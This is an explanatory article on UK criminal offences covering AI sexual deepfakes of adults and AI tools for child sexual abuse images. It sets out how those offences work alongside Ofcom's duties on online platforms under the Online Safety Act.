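# UK criminal law on AI sexual deepfakes and AI child abuse tools, and how it works with Ofcom's online safety regime

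## What the earlier law left out, and what Ofcom regulates

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, now usually made with artificial intelligence (AI), that appears to show a real person naked or in a sexual act that never happened. The same technology can produce realistic images of child sexual abuse. UK law deals with both through two separate systems. Under the criminal law, police investigate and prosecutors take people and companies to court. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, supervises the websites and apps where such images circulate.

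Two recent Acts fill gaps in older criminal statutes. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to create or request a sexual deepfake of an adult. The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, added offences covering the tools that produce abusive images.

### Images of children

Parliament passed the Protection of Children Act 1978 to stop people making and trading indecent photographs of children. Its main offences, in section 1, are taking or making such a photograph, distributing or showing it, holding it with a view to distributing or showing it, and advertising it. A child is anyone under 18, and the maximum sentence is ten years. A company can commit these offences, and a director who consented to the crime, or whose neglect led to it, is also guilty. Possessing an image with no plan to pass it on is an offence under section 160 of the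 Criminal Justice Act 1988.

By 2001, long before generative AI, the 1978 Act applied to a "pseudo-photograph", meaning an image, made by computer graphics or in any other way, "which appears to be a photograph". If the predominant impression a picture gives is that the person shown is a child, the law treats it as showing a child, even if some of the physical features are an adult's.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts prosecutions in England and Wales, tells its lawyers in *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* to charge an image as a photograph or pseudo-photograph if it would look like a photograph when printed. The CPS accepts that good AI-generated images can meet this test. The courts have also read the word "make" very broadly, to include opening an email attachment, downloading a picture onto a screen and watching a live stream. On that reading, a person who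 has an AI system generate an abuse image has plainly made one. Possession is narrower, because prosecutors must show that the accused could access the image and knew that they had it. The CPS therefore often prefers a charge of making, which can succeed even when the suspect can no longer access the file.

Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in force since April 2010, covers drawings, cartoons and computer graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. The offence requires only possession, but the image has to meet a stricter definition. It must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been produced solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must also either focus on a child's genitals or anal region or portray one of a list of sexual acts, and it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. An image that meets all three conditions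 is a "prohibited image". Section 62 excludes photographs and pseudo-photographs, and the CPS warns prosecutors against charging one kind of image under the offence meant for the other.

An AI-generated image of child sexual abuse was therefore illegal before the recent Acts, even if no camera or real victim was involved.

### Intimate images of adults

Adults had much less protection. The main offence used to be section 33 of the Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015, the so-called revenge porn law. According to the barristers' chambers 5KBW, the prosecution had to prove that someone disclosed a private sexual photograph or film without the consent of the person in it, intending to cause that person distress. Allen (2022) pointed out in *Deepfake porn and the Law Commission's final report on intimate image abuse* that even sharing an altered intimate image was not then a specific offence.

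The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, began examining the gaps in 2019 at the request of the Ministry of Justice and published its final recommendations in July 2022. Parliament responded in the Online Safety Act, which added new offences to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The offences are in section 66B, headed *Sharing or threatening to share intimate photograph or film*, and took effect on 31 January 2024.

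A person commits the basic offence by intentionally sharing a photograph or film which "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state, without that person's consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. The words "appears to show" cover deepfakes. The prosecution no longer has to prove that the defendant wanted to cause distress, but a defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, rising to 51 weeks for offences committed after a pending sentencing provision takes effect.

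Sharing an image to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or for sexual gratification, is a more serious offence and carries up to two years in prison. Threatening to share an image carries the same maximum, and the prosecution does not have to prove that the image exists.

Section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 defines "intimate state". As the text stood in April 2024, the definition covered sexual acts, exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts, and a person using the toilet. An image still falls within the definition if underwear, transparent clothing or a small digital block covers the body part. The definition excludes things of a kind ordinarily seen in public, except breastfeeding.

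Under section 66D, a person shares an image by giving it, showing it or making it available to someone else, by any means. The provider of the internet service through which a user shares an image does not count as sharing it. A social media company is therefore not guilty under section 66B merely because a user posts a deepfake on its service, and the company's responsibilities must come from other law.

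### Two gaps

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to make a realistic nude image of an adult colleague and keeps it on his phone. Section 66B does not apply because he has neither shared the image nor threatened to, though he could be guilty if he falsely claimed to have such an image and threatened to post it. The 1978 Act does not apply because his colleague is an adult. If she were 17, he would face up to ten years in prison for making the image. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), describes the creation and request offences in the 2025 Act as closing this gap, since they apply even if the image never goes online.

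The other gap concerned tools for producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Suppose the police find an AI model adapted to generate CSAM on a man's computer, but no images. The offences of making, distributing and possessing abuse images all need an image. The 1978 Act also covers stored data "capable of conversion into" an indecent photograph or pseudo-photograph, which fits an image file. Someone might argue that this wording also covers a model, which can produce such pictures but does not hold any particular one as a file does, but the government did not think the law went that far. In its factsheet on child sexual abuse material and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, it stated that making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM was already illegal but that the adapted models were not.

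Someone who supplied such a model might have faced a charge of encouraging or assisting an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007, but that charge is much harder to bring against someone who only possesses one. The 2026 Act addresses this with a new offence covering "CSA image-generators", its term for programs, files or services made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images.

### Which services the Online Safety Act covers

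The Online Safety Act places duties on companies, and most of them concern how a service works. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) sorts the regulated services into three types:

- user-to-user services, on which people can encounter content that other users generate, upload or share, such as social media;
- search services, which let people search more than one website or database;
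- services that publish pornography, which must use highly effective age checks to keep children out.

An AI-generated picture that a user posts on a social network counts as user-generated content, and the network has the same duties for it as for a picture made by a person. According to Ofcom, the Act does not cover a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users, it does not search multiple websites or databases to answer them, and it cannot generate pornographic content.

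The illegal content duties have applied to user-to-user and search services since 17 March 2025. A provider starts with a risk assessment. Ofcom's guide *Illegal content duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026) lists 17 kinds of priority illegal content that each provider must assess separately, including intimate image abuse and child sexual exploitation and abuse. The provider rates the risk of each kind on its service as negligible, low, medium or high. A new service has three months to complete its assessment, and an existing one must complete a new assessment before making any significant change to its design or operation.

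The provider must then reduce the risks it has found. It can adopt the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice, which cover areas such as content moderation and complaints, or choose its own and record why they are enough. The duties are proportionate to the findings of the risk assessment and to the provider's size and capacity. Ofcom recommends more measures for large services, defined as those with at least 7 million monthly UK users, about a tenth of the population.

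### What priority listing changes

Under section 10 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a user-to-user service must swiftly take down illegal content once the provider learns of it, through a report or otherwise. It must also manage the risks of harm identified in its risk assessment. For priority offences, which the Act lists in schedules, the provider must also take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the content, run systems designed to minimise the time it stays up, and reduce the risk of people using the service to commit or facilitate the offence. Search services have a lighter duty, which is to minimise the risk that users encounter illegal content through search results.

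Because intimate image abuse is on the list of priority offences, a social network needs measures against intimate deepfakes that work before anyone complains. If the sharing offence were not on the list, the network could do much of this work after receiving a complaint.

Making something a crime and making it a priority offence are separate steps. Schedule 6 lists offences of child sexual exploitation and abuse, while Schedule 7 lists a mix of others, including assisting suicide and threats to kill. Ministers can add to Schedule 7 by regulations, as they did in *The Online Safety Act 2023 (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2024*. Prosecutors can therefore use a new offence for some time before it changes what platforms must do. Simmons & Simmons noted in January 2026 that the offence of creating a deepfake was neither in force nor on the priority list. They therefore expected that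 Ofcom's investigation of the social network X, over images made with its Grok chatbot, would not cover the creation of the images.

### Ofcom's powers

Ofcom can require companies to hand over "any information" it needs for its online safety work, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Enforcement under the Online Safety Act*. Companies must answer accurately, completely and on time, and can expect a fine if they do not.

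Part 7 of the Online Safety Act 2023 sets out the next steps. If Ofcom has reasonable grounds to believe that a provider has broken a duty, it can issue a provisional notice of contravention that gives its reasons and invites a response. If Ofcom is still satisfied after considering any response that there was a breach, it can issue a confirmation decision, which is its final finding and can require the provider to take particular steps, pay a penalty, or both. Those steps can concern only the service's design or operation in the UK or as it affects UK users. Ofcom can order a provider to use technology that detects illegal content, but if the technology analyses users' own content, the order can cover only what they communicate publicly.

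The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The fines in the first year were far smaller. When Ofcom announced its investigation of X on 12 January, it said it had investigated more than 90 platforms and issued six fines, including its first £1 million fine, against the pornography company AVS Group (Ofcom, 2026).

If a provider does not comply, Ofcom can ask a court for an order against other businesses. One type of order requires payment companies, advertising networks or search engines to withdraw their services from the site. If that is not enough to prevent significant harm, another requires internet providers or app stores to impede access to the site from the UK. In urgent cases, the court can act before Ofcom has reached a final decision. In its update of 3 February 2026, Ofcom said the law set a high bar for blocking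 and that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

### Who has to prove what

A prosecutor must prove that a particular person or company committed a crime. Under section 66B, that means proving that the defendant intentionally shared the image, that the person shown did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. For the child image offences, the Director of Public Prosecutions must also consent to the prosecution, though in practice a Crown Prosecutor can give this consent.

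Ofcom judges the provider's systems. It does not prosecute users for making or posting deepfakes, or tell platforms which posts to remove. The January announcement states that "Ofcom is not a censor", and platforms decide whether a post is illegal. The law requires proportionate measures, so one deepfake that gets through does not by itself show a breach. A platform with poor systems can be in breach even if no court has convicted any of its users.

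The criminal law and Ofcom's regime overlap in places. A provider that ignores a confirmation decision's requirements on child sexual abuse content without reasonable excuse commits a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Opening an abuse image can also count as making it, so the 1978 Act exempts Ofcom's staff when they do this for their online safety work.

Ofcom enforces one set of platform duties across the whole UK, but criminal law varies between the UK's three legal jurisdictions. Section 66B applies only in England and Wales. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 also applies in Northern Ireland, but neither it nor the 1978 Act's image offences extend to Scotland. The priority lists therefore name some Scottish and Northern Irish offences separately. The new CSA image-generator offence, however, will apply throughout the UK.

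## The offences covering sexual deepfakes of adults

Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added sections 66E to 66H to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. Section 66E makes it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, even if the creator never shares it. Section 66F makes it an offence to request one. The other two sections contain definitions and time limits. The offences apply in England and Wales, according to advice for victims from the online safety charity SWGfL. They cover only acts committed on or after 6 February 2026.

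### Creating an image

Under section 66E, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant intentionally created a "purported intimate image" of another person, that this person did not consent, and that the defendant did not reasonably believe they had consented. The defendant's motive is irrelevant. Consent can be specific to the image or general enough to cover it. In deciding whether a belief in consent was reasonable, the court considers all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented.

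A purported intimate image must be, or include, something that looks like a photograph or film of the person but is not just a genuine one. A wholly generated picture meets this test, and so does a real face joined to someone else's body, but an obvious drawing does not. The image must also appear to show an adult in an intimate state. The definition does not mention AI, so it also covers fakes made with ordinary editing software.

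The man with the nude image of his colleague meets every part of this test. He commits the offence when he creates the image, even though it never leaves his phone. Possessing the image is not an offence under section 66E. If a friend had sent him the same image without being asked, he could keep it without breaking this law, although the friend would probably be guilty of sharing it. He could also keep an image that he made in January 2026.

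An image counts as showing an adult if the predominant impression is of someone aged 18 or over. Pseudo-photographs of children are also judged by predominant impression, so if someone alters a picture of a 25-year-old to make her look 14, the 1978 Act applies instead.

Edits such as cropping or brightening a real nude photograph fall outside the offence. The result is not a purported intimate image, because it shows nothing intimate that the original did not. This exclusion does not cover adding another person to the picture or making a clothed person appear naked. Editing out someone's underwear is less clear, since the law already treats a picture of a person in underwear as intimate. But the original did not show the bare body, so the exclusion should not cover that edit either.

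### An image altered to show swimwear

Section 66E uses the definition of "intimate state" in section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003*, which includes showing "all or part of the person's exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts". If someone alters a photograph of a woman in office clothes so that she appears to be wearing a bikini, the image seems at first to qualify, because most bikinis leave part of the breasts or buttocks bare.

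The parts under the bikini do not count as exposed. The definition includes body parts "covered only with underwear", but swimwear is not underwear in ordinary speech. It also includes obscured parts, but only those obscured "other than by clothing that a person is wearing".

Section 66D(8) excludes anything, apart from breastfeeding, that is "of a kind ordinarily seen in public". People see as much bare skin on anyone in a bikini at a beach or pool, so the altered photograph is probably lawful to create. A prosecutor could argue that nobody ordinarily sees a bikini in an office, but that argument is difficult because the exclusion depends on the kind of thing the image shows. The subsection does not mention the setting or what this particular woman would choose to wear.

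Small changes to the image can make it criminal. The definition covers body parts "visible through wet or otherwise transparent clothing", and lingerie counts as underwear. An image of a woman in ordinary swimwear can qualify if she appears to be "doing a thing which a reasonable person would consider to be sexual". An image of her in a garment much smaller than normal swimwear could be argued either way.

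Schedule 13 to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* amends other parts of section 66D but leaves all of this wording as it was.

### Requesting an image

Section 66F makes it an offence to intentionally request a purported intimate image of another person, in general or specific terms, if that person does not consent to the request and the requester does not reasonably believe that they do. It is also an offence to ask that such an image, if made, include or leave out a particular detail. The request need not be in words. Accepting an offer or meeting its conditions can be enough, so a customer who pays a seller of made-to-order deepfakes has made a request.

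The customer is guilty even if the seller never produces the image or other people have asked for the same one, and wherever in the world the seller is. A buyer in Leeds can therefore be prosecuted even when the maker is in a country whose police will not help. The law is more limited for people who encourage or assist someone else's request. According to the explanatory note to *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, they cannot be guilty of doing so under sections 45 or 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007.

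This wording is harder to apply to chatbot requests. Suppose a man posts a public message on a social network asking its chatbot for a nude image of a named woman, and the chatbot refuses. He has not created an image, and he is not guilty of attempting to create one, because the general law on attempts does not cover offences that only magistrates can try.

He has probably committed the requesting offence, though. A request can be directed to a particular person or made available to "people generally", and everyone on the network can read his post. An argument that he was addressing software, and that the human audience was incidental, looks weak because he chose to ask in public.

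If he types the same request in a private chat, only the chatbot receives it. The prosecutor would have to argue that he was asking the company that runs the chatbot, since a company is a person in law. The Act does not settle this, and ministers have described the offence differently. In *Commencement of offences relating to the creation of deepfake intimate images* (2026), a letter to the Commons Justice Committee, the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones wrote of a person "asking someone else" to create a deepfake. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons that people commit an offence if they "create – or seek to create" such content, including on X. Her description would cover a private prompt that fails, but the wording of section 66F may not.

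If the chatbot complies, the prosecutor does not need section 66F, because the ministers say the user who gave the instruction has created the image.

### Excuses, penalties and time limits

A defendant who proves a reasonable excuse has a defence to either offence. The Act gives no examples, so the courts will have to decide whether, for example, a journalist testing a service's safeguards has one. The government must review how the defence is working and publish a report by 5 February 2028, two years after the offences took effect. That duty covers only the defence, but Davies-Jones promised in her letter to keep the offences as a whole under "close and ongoing review".

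Only magistrates can try these offences. The maximum prison term is the same as for basic sharing, currently six months and rising later to 51 weeks. The court can impose a fine instead or as well. It can also make a deprivation order, which takes away the image and anything containing it, such as a phone, laptop or hard drive. After a conviction for requesting, the order can cover any purported intimate image of the same person that the offender obtained as a result of the request, even if it is not the one they asked for.

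Prosecutors normally have six months from the date of an offence to bring a case of this kind in a magistrates' court. Because a victim may not discover a deepfake within that time, section 66H allows up to three years from the offence, provided that the charge also comes within six months of the day a prosecutor has sufficient evidence. If a man makes an image in March 2026 and the prosecutor receives the evidence in May 2027, the deadline is in November 2027. If the image first comes to light in April 2029, it is too late to charge him with creating it.

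Schedule 13 to the 2026 Act will extend these time limits to the basic sharing offence and several new intimate-image offences, and move the definition of the maximum sentence to another section. These changes were not in force in July 2026, and none affects what a prosecutor must prove under sections 66E and 66F.

### From amendment to commencement

Ministers had promised to make creating sexual deepfakes an offence well before 2025. Police Professional's *Creating sexually explicit 'deepfake' images to become a criminal offence* reported on the plan while the Criminal Justice Bill was going through Parliament, but that Bill fell with the 2024 general election. The new government initially planned to include the offence in its Crime and Policing Bill.

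Campaigners wanted the law to cover creating sexual deepfakes as well as sharing them, arguing that the existence of such an image is enough to make someone feel vulnerable and violated. Solicitors Journal's *Deepfakes and the criminal law* describes ministers' clause in the Data (Use and Access) Bill as an "expedited response" to calls for wider offences. The House of Lords agreed an amendment on 5 February 2025 and Parliament adopted the Bill on 11 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*.

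The expedited clause, section 138, then had no legal effect for months because ministers had to make regulations to bring it into force, and by January 2026 they had not done so. Wiggin reports that critics accused the government of delay, and that it acted only after the controversy over sexualised images made with Grok. Davies-Jones signed the regulations on 15 January.

In *Intimate Image Abuse*, a written answer to a question in Parliament, Baroness Levitt (2026) wrote for the government that ministers bring criminal offences into force by regulations to allow time to manage the effect on the criminal justice system and prepare for enforcement. She wrote that a start date 21 days after the regulations are signed is standard practice for new offences.

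The standard practice explains only the last three weeks of the delay. Levitt did not say what preparation had taken up the previous seven months, or what had still been unfinished in the autumn but was complete by mid-January. The critics' account fits the timing better, and Davies-Jones referred in her letter to "intense public concern in recent weeks". Because criminal offences do not apply to earlier conduct, the delay also means that people who made deepfakes of adults during the January controversy cannot be guilty under section 66E, although those who shared them may be guilty under section 66B.

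### Making or supplying nudification tools

The government announced a further offence, aimed at the tools themselves, on 18 December 2025. It was part of a strategy to halve violence against women and girls, according to a BBC report excerpted in *UK to ban deepfake AI 'nudification' apps* (2025) by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added the offence to the Sexual Offences Act as section 66I, and it has been in force since 29 June 2026.

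A person commits the offence by making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a website as well as a downloadable model. A generator is anything for creating such images or facilitating their creation.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the thing for creating deepfakes. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to create them. Calling a nudification tool a fashion app is therefore not enough for a developer to avoid liability.

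The definition of a generator includes tools for making fake nudes of consenting adults, so consent is relevant only to a defence. Under that defence, the defendant must prove that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make images without consent. There are separate defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and Ofcom's online safety work. Unlike sections 66E and 66F, section 66I has no general defence of reasonable excuse, and it makes no special provision for safety researchers outside those bodies.

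The Crown Court can impose up to three years in prison, six times the present maximum for creating an image. An offender sentenced to at least 12 months is also subject to the notification rules for sex offenders, often called the sex offenders register.

Downloading or possessing a nudification tool is not an offence, but someone who uses one on a photograph of a colleague commits the lesser offence of creating an image. Someone who modifies an image model so that it will produce fake nudes of real people may be guilty under section 66I, even if they never give the model to anyone. The maximum sentence for that offence is much longer than for making the same pictures with a downloaded tool.

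The law is easy to apply to a dedicated nudification app. If the app is advertised as a way to undress people in photographs, a reasonable person would have little doubt about its purpose. Requiring customers to obtain consent in the terms of use would hardly amount to all reasonable steps if the app accepted any photograph without a check.

A general-purpose image model can produce a sexual deepfake if its safeguards fail. That possibility alone should not make it a generator, because the developer must have made or supplied it *for* that use. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) likewise describes the offence as aimed at software "designed to strip clothes from images of real people". If a model refuses such requests and its developer corrects failures, the developer probably never needs the defence.

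The wording is wider than the law firm's summary, however, because a reasonable person must consider all the circumstances and not just the design. If a company learns that thousands of people are using its model to undress strangers, and it keeps offering the feature or promotes it, a prosecutor could argue that the company is now supplying the model for that purpose, whatever it intended at first. The company would then have to show that it took *all* reasonable steps, which is hard if a rival already blocks the same requests at little cost. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot add safeguards to copies that other people already hold, so its case would rest mainly on what it did before release.

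The Home Office published guidance for police on 15 October 2026, three and a half months after the offence took effect. *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is addressed to chief officers, including those of the transport, defence and nuclear police, and covers section 66I and the three sections that supplement it. The Home Office describes its subject as tools that "create or share" fake intimate images ("nudification tools"). This description clearly fits dedicated apps but fits general-purpose models with safeguards less well. It is also looser than the Act, because a tool that only shares images is not a generator. The guidance is non-statutory, so the courts will decide such cases on the wording of section 66I.

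### Enforcement and objections

It is unclear whether anyone has yet been convicted of creating or requesting a deepfake, or of supplying a nudification tool. Police expect more reports, partly because creating deepfakes recently became a crime, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *New online reporting service for victims of intimate image abuse*. The Revenge Porn Helpline, which supports victims of all kinds of intimate image abuse, recorded 521 cases in 2015 and 22,264 in 2024.

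Campaigners argue that police investigations of image-based abuse are failing victims. On 7 October 2026, the campaign group #NotYourPorn, the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day submitted a super-complaint, a formal complaint about systemic problems in policing. It draws on police data and testimony from more than 100 survivors, according to #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*. The complaint covers image-based abuse in general, so it does not measure how the 2026 offences are working, but the same forces have to investigate those offences.

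Anonymous offenders are hard to prosecute because police must identify a suspect before anyone can bring a charge, and a victim who finds a deepfake of herself online may not know who made it. Section 66H helps a little, since the six-month limit does not begin until a prosecutor has enough evidence. But the three-year limit runs regardless, and an offender who stays hidden until it expires cannot be charged with creating the image. Ofcom can still act against the platform without anyone identifying the user.

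Suppliers abroad can also be difficult to prosecute because of where they act. Section 66I applies to UK nationals and UK companies even when they act overseas, so a British developer cannot avoid it by working from Spain. This overseas rule does not cover a foreign company acting entirely outside the UK. Prosecutors might argue that a foreign website supplies its tool in England when it serves customers there, but they would still have to bring those responsible before a court. The requesting offence partly addresses this problem by making customers liable if they ask another person for an image, but it may not cover someone who uses a foreign app alone. Section 138 does not extend the creating offence to acts overseas, even by British citizens.

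The penalties for individuals are low compared with those for related crimes. Creating a deepfake of an adult carries a maximum of six months in prison, compared with ten years for a comparable image of a child. The best defence of the six-month maximum is that creation is the least serious of several offences. An offender who also shares the image to humiliate the victim, or for sexual gratification, faces up to two years, and one who supplies the tool faces up to three. This defence is weaker in a case where a colleague made hundreds of images of the victim and shared none.

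Victims may also care more about what happens to the images than about the length of a sentence. The Crown Prosecution Service has reminded prosecutors to ask for deprivation orders so that offenders do not keep devices containing the images. Copies may also exist in online accounts, so section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates image deletion orders. These will allow a court to make an offender destroy or irrecoverably delete an image, or remove it from an internet service. An order can also cover other intimate images of the same victim, and a court that declines to make one for the images in the case must give reasons. Disobeying an order will carry up to five years in prison, compared with the present maximum of six months for creating the image.

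These orders do not yet appear to be available. Kingsley Napley wrote in May that the Act would take effect on 29 June 2026, but only some of its provisions did, and section 102 was still not in force in August. In November, Jill Powell listed newly commenced sections in *MOJ circular*, based on a Ministry of Justice notice, and section 102 was not among them. When the power comes into force, it will not apply to offences committed before that date, so someone who made a deepfake in the summer of 2026 cannot be given a deletion order for it.

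Further offences may follow. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026) invited evidence on emerging forms of abuse while ministers consider further action.

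## The offences covering AI tools for child sexual abuse images

Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reported that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which the IWF recorded age and gender.

The IWF counts an image only after assessing that it meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). The totals exclude video, which has grown even faster. According to the government's factsheet on child sexual abuse material and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, which implies 13 the year before.

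These figures cover only the material the IWF found. Some of the rise could come from more searching or more public reports, and images that offenders keep on their own devices may never reach the IWF. The IWF also monitors abuse material worldwide, so the totals do not measure how much is made in the UK.

Report Remove, a service that helps children stop explicit images of themselves from circulating, has received 420 reports in 2026 of images the child believed were faked or altered. The total for all of 2025 was 397, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). Because children make these reports themselves, more searching by the IWF cannot explain the increase, although greater awareness of the service might.

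None of these numbers is a count of the tools, and a single adapted AI model can produce any number of images. There is less evidence about the tools. The factsheet describes one anonymous web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. It also states that offenders sell such models to each other for significant profits.

### What section 46A covers

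Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003, but had not taken effect by 25 August 2026. Under section 46A, it is an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or for facilitating their creation. It is also an offence to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing, which the Act calls a CSA image-generator.

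As in section 66I, a "thing" can be a file or a service, so the offence can cover both a model on a laptop and a website that produces images for paying customers. Someone who advertises an adapted model commits the offence by offering it, even if nobody buys it. The word "facilitating" extends the offence to a component that produces no images itself but helps another program produce them.

CSA images include photographs and pseudo-photographs of children, and drawings and obvious computer graphics that count as prohibited images. A tool made only to generate cartoon images of child abuse is therefore a CSA image-generator in England and Wales.

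The man whose computer holds an adapted model but no images commits an offence under section 46A by possessing the model. Prosecutors must prove that he had the model and that someone made or adapted it for creating CSA images, or for facilitating their creation. They do not have to prove that he used it or planned to.

The factsheet states that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers." The wording of section 46A largely supports this for general-purpose models, since a model built to make ordinary pictures does not become a CSA image-generator because an offender gets an illegal image out of it. But the section contains no exemption for developers, and a company that adapted a model for making abuse images would also be guilty of the offence.

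### Defences and penalties

The defendant has to prove any defence. A person charged with possession has a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. A person charged with possessing, supplying or offering a tool has a defence if they did not know, or have cause to suspect, what it was. A buyer who ignored obvious hints in an advertisement would fail that test. Neither defence applies to making or adapting a tool.

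Other defences protect people acting to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings, anywhere in the world. The intelligence agencies and people doing Ofcom's online safety work have their own defences. There is no general defence of reasonable excuse.

The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and an offender sentenced to at least 12 months becomes subject to the sex offender notification rules. The offence also covers acts by UK nationals and UK companies abroad. Victims of slavery or trafficking who are compelled to commit it cannot use the defence that the Modern Slavery Act 2015 gives them for many other crimes.

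The tool offence carries a maximum of five years, half the maximum for making an indecent image of a child. When police find both a tool and the images it produced, prosecutors will probably treat the images as the main charge. The tool offence matters most when there are no images, or when the suspect supplies the tool to others. The result can then be odd, because a customer who makes one realistic image faces a maximum sentence twice as long as that of a seller with hundreds of customers. Prosecutors who want a longer sentence for the seller could still try the older charge of encouraging or assisting an offence.

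Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland, with the same five-year maximum. The Scottish offence defines CSA images more narrowly, covering only photographs and pseudo-photographs. Possessing a tool made solely to create cartoon images of child sexual abuse would therefore be a crime in England but not, under this offence, in Scotland. The factsheet does not mention this difference.

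### How it differs from the nudification-tool offence

Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) notes that the offences on CSA image generators and nudification tools apply to companies as well as individuals. The offences differ in most other respects.

| | CSA image-generator (section 46A) | Nudification tool (section 66I) |
|---|---|---|
| Possession | An offence | Not an offence |
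| Fault | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating CSA images or facilitating their creation; for possession and supply, the defendant must prove innocent ignorance | A reasonable person would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating deepfakes |
| Main defences | Unrequested receipt; no knowledge or cause to suspect | All reasonable steps to prevent images without consent |
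| Defences for official work | Crime prevention and investigation, intelligence agencies, Ofcom | Criminal investigations, intelligence agencies, Ofcom |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |

Consent largely explains why Parliament criminalised possessing AI tools for making child sexual abuse images but not possessing nudification tools. An adult can agree to appear in a fake intimate image, so a nudification tool could conceivably be used lawfully, whereas a child's agreement cannot make an abuse image lawful.

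The adult offence may reach further in one respect. A prosecutor might be able to use section 66I against a company that keeps offering a general-purpose model after learning that customers use it to digitally undress strangers. If the customers are making sexual abuse images of children instead, section 46A does not fit the facts well. It depends on whether someone made or adapted the model for that purpose, and the company's later knowledge does not alter how it was made. The company might still be guilty of another crime, such as assisting its customers' offences.

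### A model-hosting site that receives a report

Some websites let people upload AI models for others to download. Without an exemption, a company running such a site could be guilty of possessing or supplying any CSA image-generator among its users' files. Section 46B therefore protects internet companies that merely carry data, keep temporary copies to speed up delivery, or store files for users.

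The storage exemption has three conditions. The person who uploaded the file must not have been acting under the company's authority or control. The company must not have known, when it received the file, that it was or contained a CSA image-generator. Once the company knows, it must promptly remove the file or disable access to it.

Suppose a child protection charity writes to the site, identifying a file and attaching an advertisement in which the uploader offers the file for making abuse images. Until the company receives that letter, it is protected by its ignorance, and section 46B does not require it to search for such files. Duties to look for illegal content come from Ofcom's regime. According to DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026), that regime is now extending automated detection of known abuse images to pornography sites.

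Once staff have read the charity's message, the company would struggle to deny that it knows about the file. The Act sets no deadline in hours or days, but a company that removed the file on Monday afternoon would have a strong case that it acted promptly, unlike one that left it up for a month while debating what to do. If the company disables access and keeps a copy for the police, the defence for criminal investigations should cover that copy.

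If an anonymous user writes only that a model "looks illegal", the company may have cause to suspect the file without knowing what it is. In that case, the general defence for people who did not know what they had would fail, because it requires that they had no cause to suspect. The storage exemption is more generous to hosts because it lasts until the company knows, but courts can treat a deliberate refusal to investigate as knowledge.

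The exemption probably does not protect a site that runs the model on its own computers so that visitors can generate images. Such a site does more than store a user's file, and section 46A expressly covers services.

### Company directors and managers

If a company loses the exemption and commits the offence, its directors, managers, company secretaries and similar officers may also be guilty under section 46C if they consent to the offence or connive in it, which roughly means knowing about it and letting it happen. Equivalent rules apply to partnerships and unincorporated associations.

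A director who reads the charity's message and tells staff to leave a popular file online has consented to the offence. Failing to arrange for anyone to read such messages may be bad management, but that alone is neither consent nor connivance.

The Protection of Children Act 1978 is stricter, because under it a director can be guilty of a company's offence if their neglect led to it. A director could therefore be criminally liable through neglect for a single abuse image on the company's servers, but not for a model that can produce thousands of them. A possible justification is that staff can usually recognise an abuse image but cannot tell what a model is for by inspecting its file.

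### Guides to making images

Since 2015 it has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to possess a "paedophile manual", an item containing advice or guidance about abusing children sexually. The original definition left out guidance on making pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. The factsheet reports that in 2023 the IWF found guides to producing AI-generated abuse images, including one that offenders had shared widely on dark web forums.

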